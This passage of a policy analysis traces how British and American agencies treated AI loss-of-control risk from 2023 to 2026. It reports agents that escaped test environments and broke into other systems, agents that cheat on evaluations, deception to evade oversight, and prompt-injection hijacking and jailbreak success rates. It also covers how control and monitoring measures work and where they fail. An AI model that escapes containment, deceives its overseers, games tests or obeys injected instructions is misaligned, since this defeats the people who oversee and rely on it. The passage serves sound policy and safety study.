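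Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, raised a different objection. She took the new partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for defence. Such systems can be hacked, and adversaries may be able to extract sensitive training data. Khlaaf welcomed the possibility that the institute would investigate these risks, but feared that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would lead to the systems being approved before they were ready. She wanted evaluators to be insulated from partnerships with industry.

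Kyle's letter gives the defence partnership a narrower purpose, which is to assess how far advanced AI could help with science that has both military and civilian uses. This is testing, and nothing in the February texts gives the institute a role in deploying AI for the armed forces. Khlaaf's point about independence is stronger. The press release that announced the new name also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services and to support growth. Another unit of the department negotiated the agreement, but the institute tests Anthropic's models, using access that the company gives voluntarily. Closer ties with the security services also make the institute harder to check from outside. Its research agenda omits details of its work on dual-use science, and the institute says it cannot publish all its methods and aims because they are sensitive, so outsiders can't tell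 whether its scrutiny in that area is superficial.

The claim that the institute's work "won't change" was wrong about crime, where the government added a team, and doubtful about bias. It also understated the change on loss of control, because the institute was about to expand that work.

### From MI5 to the prime minister

Later in 2025 other parts of the British state took up the subject too. The government commissioned the research organisation RAND Europe to study how the country should prepare for loss of control incidents, and RAND published its report in July. According to the House of Lords Library, it recommended three kinds of measures:

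- For detection, governments and developers should agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for recognising it.
- For escalation, developers should decide in advance whom to alert and what to do, and governments should consider compulsory reporting and protection for whistleblowers.
- For containment, developers should prepare measures that work quickly and can adapt to the incident.

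Ministers would probably not have funded planning for a loss-of-control emergency if they had dropped the subject, though such planning doesn't imply that an emergency is likely. The call for a shared definition was apt, because British officials had by then used "loss of control", "autonomous systems" and "the models themselves" to mean much the same thing.

In October Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, the domestic security service, included loss of control in his annual account of threats to the country. The Lords Library quotes him on possible future risks from autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control". He said he was not forecasting film plots, but that it would be reckless to ignore AI's potential to cause harm, and he named the institute alongside MI5 and GCHQ as bodies that should be thinking about it. He gave no estimate of probability and described no incident.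 His speech shows that the security services did not limit AI risk to misuse, whereas the February press release had seemed to.

A member of Parliament then used McCallum's phrase in a written question. Unlike Kyle, Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister in the technology department, named loss of control in his reply, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025). He said that one of the institute's research priorities was tracking the abilities that could help AI to evade human control, and he mentioned the Alignment Project, through which the institute funds outside research. Ten months after the renaming, a minister had again named the risk and assigned it to the institute in the same text.

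The institute moved to the Cabinet Office in July 2026. The UK government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, divides the technology department's functions among other departments and also makes the Cabinet Office responsible for AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector. A new AI Taskforce, with an adviser to the prime minister, would concentrate on growth and public services. The fact sheet does not change the institute's remit. Like the technology department before it, the Cabinet Office both promotes AI and oversees the body that tests it. The main difference is that the Cabinet Office serves the prime minister directly.

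On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Andy Burnham, the prime minister, and the next day he read parts of the letter to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question prime ministers. According to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the institute reported evidence that companies are using AI to develop AI faster. It believed, though it remained highly uncertain, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) adds that the institute saw significant limitations in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems.

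Burnham turned this into a principle, that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" that he wanted governments to agree on:

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
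4. AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham promised that Britain would seek agreement on a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 G20 presidency and that he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. He also promised that the institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

In 2023 the prime minister had sounded calmer than the officials, but in 2026 Burnham spoke of a "dangerous tipping point" while the institute stressed how little anyone knew about whether AI could build better AI without people. The institute's caution is the better guide to the evidence, but Burnham's statement does show how much more prominent the subject had become. It had gone from a paragraph near the end of a minister's statement in February 2025 to the first of a prime minister's four demands.

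### A remit without a statute

Several 2026 texts restate the institute's purpose. In April, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described its role as building an evidence base on risks, in reply to a question about compulsory safety assessments. The fullest restatement came on 7 September, after agents in several tests, including one of the institute's own, had gone beyond what their operators intended. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that the government had set up the institute to understand the most advanced systems and their risks, to help developers "strengthen security and alignment" before release, and to provide independent evidence for policy. This account includes later work among the founding aims, although prevention had hardly featured when the institute was founded. In November, the mission statement on the AI Security Institute's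 government page still named no particular risk.

The government has not put any of this into law. In January 2025 it said it intended to make the institute a statutory body, and the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites media reports of a bill that would also have made the companies' voluntary safety commitments binding. By December 2025 Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, was considering action in specific areas instead of one comprehensive bill, according to the Lords Library.

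Pressure for legislation grew in 2026. The House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter of 4 September from Onwurah to Narayan, asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Narayan's statement three days later contained no plan for a law on frontier AI. He said he would consider whether to strengthen protections for autonomous systems through existing cyber-security guidance and a forthcoming statutory code of practice. He also pointed to £115 million for two programmes, one on biosecurity and one to build a government capability for responding to incidents with AI agents. The second programme is close to what RAND had been asked to consider.

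The British institute's access to new models is voluntary, and it was interrupted the same month. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. The institute regained access after 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the institute a "security research body" and want it to support a British industry of private AI testers as well. They think this would require a political decision to widen its mandate.

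The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, goes furthest towards a law. The committee, which Byrne chairs, warned that loss of control, misuse and other harms might outpace the country's ability to understand and reduce them. It found ten gaps in the British framework. The most relevant to loss of control are the lack of powers to obtain models for testing, to enforce containment while companies train and use models internally, and to halt a deployment. The committee also proposed a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

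These powers would help the institute more than a statute that only listed its tasks, because a list would not give it access to a model that a company refused to share. A list would, however, make it harder for a minister to drop loss of control the way Kyle dropped bias. Burnham's announcement twelve days later included neither the powers nor such a statute. The only bill promised in it is on cyber security, and would toughen the rules for essential services, data centres and managed IT providers.

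## The American position, 2023 to January 2025: evasion of human control as a national security capability

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required the Commerce Department to make companies report on their most powerful models. A British parliamentary committee was still asking for legal powers over AI developers in November 2026. Evasion of human control appears in the order once, as an example in a definition, and the order created no programme to study it.

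### The definition, clause by clause

The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), to give the order its full title, applies to "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models that could serve attackers as well as ordinary users. The definition has four parts:

1. The kind of model. It learns from broad data, generally by self-supervision (finding patterns in raw material that nobody has labelled). It has at least tens of billions of parameters and works in a wide range of contexts. Small or specialised systems fall outside.
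2. The level of danger. The model performs well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the national economy, or public health and safety. It also qualifies if somebody could easily modify it to do so.
3. Three examples of the danger. A model might make it much easier for non-experts to build or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically. Or it might permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".
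4. Safeguards. A model still counts if its developer has added technical measures to stop users from exploiting the dangerous capability.

The third example is narrower than loss of control. It leaves out the passive form, because officials can stop checking an AI system's decisions without being deceived. It also leaves out a system that evades control openly, for instance by copying itself faster than engineers can delete the copies. The definition concerns how well a model performs at dangerous tasks, so it covers capability but not propensity.

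The wording also doesn't make clear who does the evading. The natural reading is that a model hides its actions from the people in charge of it, but "permitting" would also fit a trader who uses a model to hide losses from a bank's supervisors. The clause on safeguards favours the second reading because it concerns users who take advantage of a capability, whereas a model could deceive its developer without any user prompting it.

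Paul Scharre of CNAS, a Washington think tank on security policy, called all three dangers "somewhat speculative" in a 2023 commentary on the order, but added that the best existing models showed early signs of the abilities involved. He thus treated evasion of control as no more speculative than the weapons and cyberattacks listed beside it.

### What a developer had to report

The order based its reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. It gave the commerce secretary 90 days to require reports from companies that were developing dual-use foundation models or planned to develop them.

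The order imposed its reporting duty without an agreed test for whether a model could evade control. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23. Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

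Suppose a company planned to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations on a cluster of exactly that size. At full speed, training would take two million seconds, or about 23 days. Real clusters run below their theoretical maximum, and at 40% of it the job would take about 58 days. The company would have had to tell the government:

- where the cluster was and how much computing power it had;
- what training it was doing or planning, and how it protected that work from intruders;
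- who owned and held the model's weights, and how it protected them;
- the results of its red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behaviour, and what it had done about them.

NIST was to write guidance on such tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four subjects: biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and "the possibility for self-replication or propagation".

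Suppose the company had tested whether its model could copy itself to another server and whether it would lie to a supervisor about a mistake. It would have had to report the first result. The second does not clearly fall under any of the four subjects, although it is closer to the definition's third example. A company that had run neither test would have had nothing to report, because the interim rule covered only tests that companies had already chosen to run. The reporting duty also gave the Commerce Department no power to delay a release.

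The computing threshold made the third example almost irrelevant to who had to report. The interim rule covered a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations but not one trained with a quarter of that computing power, regardless of how capable either was of deception.

### What reached US AISI

The Biden administration announced US AISI in November 2023 to support the Commerce Department's work under the order. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, released a strategic vision for it in May 2024, as the second AI summit opened in Seoul. The department announced plans for a global network of AI safety institutes at the same time. Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024) summed up the institute's task as establishing metrics and standards for testing AI. That description could include autonomy, deception and control, but it mentions none of them.

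In July the institute published draft guidelines for developers, numbered NIST AI 800-1. The draft, US AISI's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), quotes the order's definition in full, but its own list of dangers changes the meaning of the third example. Along with weapons, cyberattacks and sexual abuse imagery, the list includes the risk that models will "aid deception and obfuscation". This wording describes deception as something people do with a model's help, and it omits human control. An endnote also excludes accidental harms to public safety, which would probably include most unintended loss of control.

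The method in the draft has the same limit. Developers are to write threat profiles, each naming a dangerous capability, somebody who might use it, and the malicious task they could accomplish. This works well for chemical weapons, where the profile might combine a model's knowledge of chemistry, a terrorist group and a nerve agent. It does not work for a model that conceals its actions from its developer, because there is no malicious person to name. Some of the draft's advice would still help against such a model, including restricting access to the weights and halting development when safeguards are inadequate.

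Autonomy entered the institute's instructions three months later. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Biden signed on 24 October, made US AISI the government's main point of contact with developers for voluntary testing. The Commerce Department was to establish a lasting capability to test unreleased models for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy". Within 180 days, the institute was to seek early access to at least two frontier models and assess whether they could:

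- aid offensive cyber operations;
- speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons;
- "autonomously carry out malicious behavior";
- automate the development and deployment of other models with such capabilities.

The last two items brought US AISI's instructions closer to loss of control than anything before them. "Malicious behavior" still suggests crime, but the phrase would cover a model that began an attack by itself as well as one that carried out an attack alone on a criminal's orders. The memorandum also recognised accidents as a source of risk, whereas the draft guidelines had excluded them. However, the list of tests does not mention deception or the evasion of oversight.

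Autonomy also received less support than the other dangers. The memorandum told US AISI to issue guidance on measuring biological, chemical and cyber capabilities, and on risks such as harassment and impersonation, but did not list autonomy. It gave two agencies 120 days to develop classified tests, the National Security Agency for cyber threats and the Department of Energy for nuclear and radiological ones. No agency received a similar order for autonomy.

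US AISI published the second draft of its guidelines, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, on 15 January 2025. Deception and obfuscation are no longer among the draft's examples of misuse and appear only in the definition that the institute copied from the order. The draft has one appendix on chemical and biological misuse and another on cyber misuse, and it still excludes accidents.

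The following table compares the risks, tests or topics that each text lists:

| Text | Autonomy | Deception | Evasion of human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, definition (October 2023) | No | Yes, as a means of evasion | Yes |
| Executive order, interim reporting list (October 2023) | Self-replication only | No | No |
| NIST AI 800-1, first draft (July 2024) | No | Yes, as a form of misuse | Only in the quoted definition |
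| National Security Memorandum, tests for US AISI (October 2024) | Yes | No | No |
| National Security Memorandum, guidance topics (October 2024) | No | No | No |
| NIST AI 800-1, second draft (January 2025) | No | Only in the quoted definition | Only in the quoted definition |

### The joint tests of late 2024

By then US AISI and UK AISI had jointly tested two unreleased models: an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. Their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covers biology, cyber capabilities, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. Their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* covers the same areas except safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests, and both shared their findings with the developers before release.

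Some tests were sets of questions. In others, the model acted as an agent. The testers' software sent it a task and a description of the available tools, turned its reply into a command, ran the command on an isolated virtual computer and sent back the result. This continued until the model succeeded or ran out of steps. Experts also watched the models at work, and they tried to get past Claude's safeguards with jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse.

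In the table below, the figure in brackets is the score of the best comparison model.

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology research questions (US AISI) | Mostly well below human experts; better with software tools | Similar to the best comparison models; better with software tools |
| 40 public cyber challenges (US AISI) | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| Cyber challenges at "apprentice" level (UK AISI) | 36% (29%) | 46% (46%) |
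| Improving a machine-learning model (US AISI) | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software engineering (UK AISI) | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| General reasoning (UK AISI) | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |
| Safeguards | Public jailbreaks succeeded in most cases | Not a domain |
| Evading human control | Not a domain | Not a domain |

On the machine-learning task, 0% means no improvement and 100% means the largest improvement people had achieved. The o1 figure for apprentice-level challenges comes from the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), whereas the institutes' online summary gives 36%. The o1 scores may be too low, because the early version the institutes received had trouble using tools and formatting its answers.

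Neither technical report has a section on deception, self-replication or resistance to oversight. The closest topic they cover is software and AI development, which is relevant because a model that can improve other models could speed up AI progress beyond what people can supervise. UK AISI had placed this ability under "autonomous systems" in its February 2024 plan, and the October 2024 memorandum included a version of it. But testing how well a model speeds up another model's training doesn't show whether it could or would hide anything from its overseers.

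The institutes did not explain the gap, and one or both may have tested for evasion without reporting it. UK AISI withheld its biological findings on both models, so it may have withheld other results too. The institutes also had little time. In their report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) call the findings preliminary and warn against treating them as evidence that a model is safe to release.

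Other testers did look at the subject. OpenAI (2024) published a system card for o1, a report on the model's abilities and risks, on the day of its release. OpenAI's outside red teamers covered "deceptive alignment", in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* records a separate assessment of the new Claude by the non-profit METR. At least a basic government test of evasion would therefore have been feasible in late 2024.

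Besides the two American and British exercises that autumn, US AISI ran a pilot with its British and Singaporean counterparts to learn how to test together. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general benchmarks unrelated to control, including one for performance in fourteen languages.

### Existing powers and missing work

The best argument for the American approach is that it gave the president legal authority to demand information about this risk from AI companies. Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, and a president can't compel a company to hand over information merely because researchers worry about its products. The Defense Production Act provided that authority for matters of national defence. By listing evasion of human control as a security capability, the Biden administration could apply the Act to an uncertain risk as well as more familiar ones.

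Because the American definition depends on what a model can do or could easily be modified to do, it also kept the government out of the experts' dispute over how plausible catastrophic loss of control is. The duty to report planned training meant that officials could learn of a powerful model before it existed, whereas the British institute sees a model when a company offers it.

However, a clause in a definition determines which models an order covers without directing anyone to do any work. The order assigned specific work on cyber and biological risks, but nothing comparable on evasion of human control. For cyber risks, it set up pilot projects in which the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security would use AI to find flaws in government software. For biological risks, it commissioned a study from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine and a system for screening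 orders of synthetic DNA. When the order directed NIST to develop ways of evaluating dangerous capabilities, it gave cybersecurity and biosecurity as its examples.

There are faint signs that the clause influenced other officials' priorities. In a report on models with widely available weights, NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, recommended research into "risks of human deception" alongside weapons and cyber risks. The interim reporting list included self-replication, which the definition had not mentioned. But in the guidelines for developers, where the clause might have had the most practical effect, US AISI first turned it into a kind of misuse and then dropped it. The security framing probably made that easier, because security agencies mostly plan for hostile people, and the ambiguous wording allowed the third danger to be read as a threat from such people too.

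The objection is therefore largely right about the first year. It is weaker for the period after October 2024, when the memorandum explicitly required US AISI to test for autonomy. The difficulty by then was time, because the 180-day deadline for the first tests fell on 22 April 2025, three months after Biden was due to leave office.

### The revocation

President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that a later order, from 2026, contains some similar tasks. In January 2025, however, nothing replaced the parts that mattered for loss of control:

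- The Commerce Department no longer had instructions to collect reports on training runs, model weights and red-team results, including tests of self-replication.
- The duty to report large computing clusters lapsed, along with the thresholds of 10^26 and 10^23 operations for models.
- NIST lost the order's instruction to write guidelines for red-team testing. Its guidelines on misuse were still a draft.
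- The definition, the only part of the order that mentioned evasion of human control, ceased to have any force.

The rescission did not abolish US AISI, whose testing arrangements with companies had always been voluntary. The memorandum of October 2024 was a separate directive, so its instructions did not lapse automatically with the order. Work on the guidelines also continued for a while, because they rested partly on the National AI Initiative Act, which only Congress can repeal. US AISI (2025) had invited comments on the second draft until 15 March, and NIST kept the invitation open when it updated the notice on 4 February. The government was therefore still consulting the public on a draft that quoted the evasion clause from the revoked order. In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the institute and turned its attention to "demonstrable risks".

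## The American position since 2025: demonstrable risks, then control incidents

Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced on 3 June 2025 that US AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It would stay inside NIST. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gives the centre six tasks:

1. Develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry write voluntary standards.
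2. Make voluntary agreements with AI companies, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks".
3. Assess the capabilities of American and adversaries' AI systems, the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition.
4. Look for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) and "other covert, malicious behavior".
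5. Develop evaluation methods with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies.
6. Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and help to ensure American dominance of international AI standards.

Loss of control does not appear in the statement. Lutnick's examples of demonstrable risks are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Biden's National Security Memorandum listed the same three and a fourth, "system autonomy", which was the closest item to loss of control.

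The fourth task does concern model behaviour, but only in adversaries' models, and the context suggests that it refers to behaviour planted by a foreign government. An American model that learned in training to deceive its operators would fall, if anywhere, under a general sentence about finding "vulnerabilities and threats" in systems from the US and abroad.

Early commentators disagreed about how much had changed. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie's notice for an advocacy group, described the same core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025) saw a shift in emphasis from safety to secure innovation. He also found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, because Lutnick promised to hold AI to national security standards but said these standards would no longer limit innovators. MacKenzie is right about tests for weapons and hacking, which continued,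 but not about autonomy.

### The case for demonstrable risks

Lutnick based his own argument on innovation, saying that officials had for too long used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". On this view, limiting an institute to a short list of risks that testers can demonstrate removes the pretext that an open-ended list would give officials to interfere with companies.

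Another argument for a short list is that the centre cannot compel companies to hand over their models, and they will volunteer more readily if they know what the testers are looking for and trust them not to regulate. The centre's later record gives this some support. US AISI had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and by May 2026 the centre had added Google, Microsoft and xAI, although by then these companies had other reasons to stay on good terms with the government.

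The statement doesn't define "demonstrable". If it means that testers have already shown the danger, leaving out loss of control was defensible in June 2025, since the *International AI Safety Report* had found five months earlier that existing systems could not undermine human control. But the three named risks don't clearly meet that standard either. The government was willing to test whether chatbots could help terrorists build chemical weapons without waiting for one to do so. Testers measure whether a model has knowledge or skills that would help, and they can also measure its capacity for deception or self-replication. The British institute already had tests for replication when Lutnick spoke.

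If "demonstrable" means only that a test could reveal the danger, the active form of loss of control qualifies. Leaving a risk out of a mandate also makes it less likely that anyone will test for it.

### Control as a research goal in the AI Action Plan

*America's AI Action Plan*, published by the White House in July 2025, made the centre the lead body for evaluating frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers. According to NIST, the centre took the plan as its instruction to work with leading American AI companies. The centre was also to look for backdoors and malicious behaviour in foreign systems and to measure how far Chinese models repeat their government's positions. These tasks closely follow the June statement.

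The plan separately called for research on interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output), control and resistance to attack. It proposed a programme under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with the centre as a partner. The stated reason was that developers often cannot explain what their models do, which makes the models hard to predict and therefore hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake.

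Control thus entered American policy as a condition for using AI, whereas the British institute had presented it as protection against a danger. This difference matters less for research than for testing. A general who wants a dependable targeting system and a scientist who fears losing control of a model both need to know whether a system will follow instructions, so they could fund many of the same experiments. But the plan did not add control to the risks for which the centre should evaluate models. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) also omits control from its summary of the plan, which it describes as a call to examine and remove onerous regulations.

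### Chinese models, hijacked agents and cheating

Most of the centre's published work concerned attackers. In September 2025 it compared models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, with leading American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The centre also tested hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page, and an AI agent that reads them follows them instead of its user's. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow such instructions.

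US AISI had begun its work on hijacking before it was renamed. In January 2025 it tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent in 11% of attempts, and the strongest new attack the testers devised succeeded in 81%. An agent can therefore look safe in a standard test because nobody has yet designed an attack for it.

Hijacking is a security failure but not a loss of control under the 2025 definition, because a hijacked agent still does what a person wants, even though that person is an attacker. Some remedies address both problems. For example, requiring approval for payments prevents an agent from sending money unapproved, whether on a thief's instructions or on its own initiative.

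The centre's work on agents that cheat in evaluations was the clearest case of research on a system's own conduct. For example, an agent can pass a hacking exercise by finding a published solution, without showing any hacking skill and without an attacker telling it to cheat. This is a mild form of misalignment, but it also makes evaluation scores unreliable, so the centre could easily study it under a mandate about reliable evaluations.

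In January 2026 the centre asked for public comments on the security of AI agents. It asked about hijacking and backdoors, and also about models that threaten security without any attacker, for instance by pursuing misaligned goals. The agent standards initiative followed a few weeks later. NIST says the initiative is meant to help agents become widely adopted, operate securely on behalf of their users and work with one another. Operating securely for a user includes not acting against that user's wishes, but the initiative was mainly about trade and protection from intruders.

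The centre also evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and agreed to help the General Services Administration evaluate AI for federal purchase. This work shows that staff could approach loss of control through measurement and agent security even though the mission statement left it out, but it does not amount to a programme on the subject like Britain's.

### From the May agreements to the White House

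The centre lost much of its public role in the months when the subject became urgent. In April 2026 it gained a director who held the post for only days, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. His successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

On 5 May the centre announced its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI for early access to their models. Gold, citing people familiar with the events, reports in *‘It feels like early COVID’* that the centre deleted the announcement a few days later at the request of the White House, which said it would conflict with an executive order Trump was planning to sign. The sources did not say that the agreements themselves had lapsed.

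Trump signed the order on 2 June. The text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary review with three main parts:

- The government develops a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking.
- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
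- Developers can give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before they release them to other trusted partners.

The order does not name the centre. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the work, and the commerce secretary, acting through NIST, is only consulted. Under one clause, the section cannot be read as authorising compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

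Whether a model is covered depends only on its "advanced cyber capabilities". This is narrower than Lutnick's statement, which included biological and chemical risks, and much narrower than Biden's order. A model that was expert at hiding its mistakes from its supervisors, but no better at hacking than its predecessors, would not qualify. Under the section on crime, the attorney general is to prioritise cases against anyone who "utilizes AI" to break into computers. That wording fits a criminal who uses an agent better than it fits an agent that breaks in without being asked.

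Three days later Trump issued a separate memorandum on AI in national security. According to the Congressional Research Service, it requires the AI systems that national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". This follows the Action Plan, which treats control as a quality the government wants in its own tools. The Research Service also saw the June order as continuing a shift from AI safety, such as aligning systems with human values, towards protecting AI from outside threats.

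The administration chose the voluntary approach even though it had stronger powers, which it also used. Gold writes that the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models over concerns that users could bypass the models' safeguards. Defenders of the lighter approach told her they wanted to stay flexible because the field moves so fast that fixed rules could soon be out of date. Officials also feared that regulation would let China get ahead.

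Gold's sources also said that the White House told the centre to step back and stop communicating with the public, and kept it out of interagency meetings. Some officials wanted to route testing through the NSA, while others thought only the centre had the right staff. The Associated Press reports that the centre stopped publishing its findings on how safely certain AI systems performed, and that members of Congress began asking why in August. An instruction to stay silent would explain why publication stopped, but neither account quotes a specific order to stop publishing evaluations.

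The centre's silence makes its work on loss of control harder to judge. Until the spring of 2026, a reader could compare its mission statement with its published tests. After that, it could have tested models for deception or self-replication without the public knowing. Some of its people took the danger seriously. According to Gold, Paul Christiano, formerly its senior technical adviser, estimated a 20–30% chance that current alignment and control methods would fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

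### The change of name

On 29 September, Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), the order that renamed AI "super intelligence", or SI. The order is probably the basis of the centre's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which was in use by 16 October. It doesn't explain why the other words in the name were reordered, though this may simply have kept the abbreviation close to the old one. The NSA's AI Security Center also became the Super Intelligence Security Center between June and October.

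The new name did not change the centre's task. The order gave "super intelligence" the legal definition that AI already had and exempted existing rules, contracts and grants (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). It also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a definition for Congress. The change can mislead readers of American government texts, because since September 2026 the term has covered any AI system, including a spam filter, whereas Sunak used "superintelligence" in 2023 to mean a future system.

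*Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that leaders of the largest AI companies signed a separate accord on the same day. The Associated Press describes a voluntary safety pact from that month, under which Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" after reports that systems had escaped their makers' control. The administration has not said how it will check whether companies comply.

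In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The former officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that political staff could tone down findings that embarrass the AI industry. Others expect the centre to gain influence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president.

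Both outcomes are possible, but the formal position was never very independent, because the commerce secretary already answered to Trump. Still, NIST has a long reputation for neutral measurement and its own procedures for reviewing publications. An informal line to the White House could bypass both and would leave fewer records for Congress to examine.

### The Key Practices of October 2026

On 16 October the centre published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), guidance on what to do when AI agents act outside their instructions. The guidance responded to incidents that summer in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. It is the first American text since Biden's revoked order to deal directly with the evasion of human control, and it covers the subject much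 more fully than the order did.

The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Hale (2026) adds in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that it particularly concerns unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. Testers often switch off safeguards to see what a model can do, so an agent may be most dangerous before its public release.

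The guidance sorts ten practices into five stages:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls. 2. Get the organisation and its staff ready to respond. |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Check and protect the monitoring systems. |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Limit and shut down the activity. |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before restarting the agent. |
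| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify the government. 10. Share information publicly. |

Much of this is ordinary computer security. Companies should give an agent only the access it needs, limit it to approved parts of the network, and use each test environment only once. They should also tell the agent clearly what lies outside its task, which would help when it misunderstands its instructions.

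Other recommendations make sense only if the agent itself may work against the controls. Companies should:

- restrict communication between agents, to prevent unauthorised coordination;
- find and close routes by which an agent could persist on a system, especially by copying model weights or running a model unmonitored;
- assume that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities";
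- build ways to cut off an agent quickly, and rehearse using them.

These resemble the work of the British institute's control team. The attention to copied weights also returns to a concern in Biden's order, under which companies were to report tests of self-replication.

The agencies also questioned how AI companies supervise their agents. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in October that leading companies had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain models in tests, because there is too much data for people to read. Johnson (2026) reports his testimony in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* and notes that the agencies' guidance warns against relying on AI monitors alone. The guidance also recommends using independent auditors, writing policies on when to shut a test down, and having senior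 executives decide whether to pause or restart a project.

All ten practices are voluntary, including the one on notifying the government. Biden's order had required companies to report the results of certain tests, whether or not anything had gone wrong. Under the Key Practices, a company decides whether an event counts as an incident, how serious it was and whether to tell anyone.

### What counts as a control incident

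The central term is the "SI control incident". In the agencies' definition, one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The definition has several parts that decide what falls inside it:

- The agent must be the source. A cybersecurity incident, by contrast, concerns the system or information that suffers the damage.
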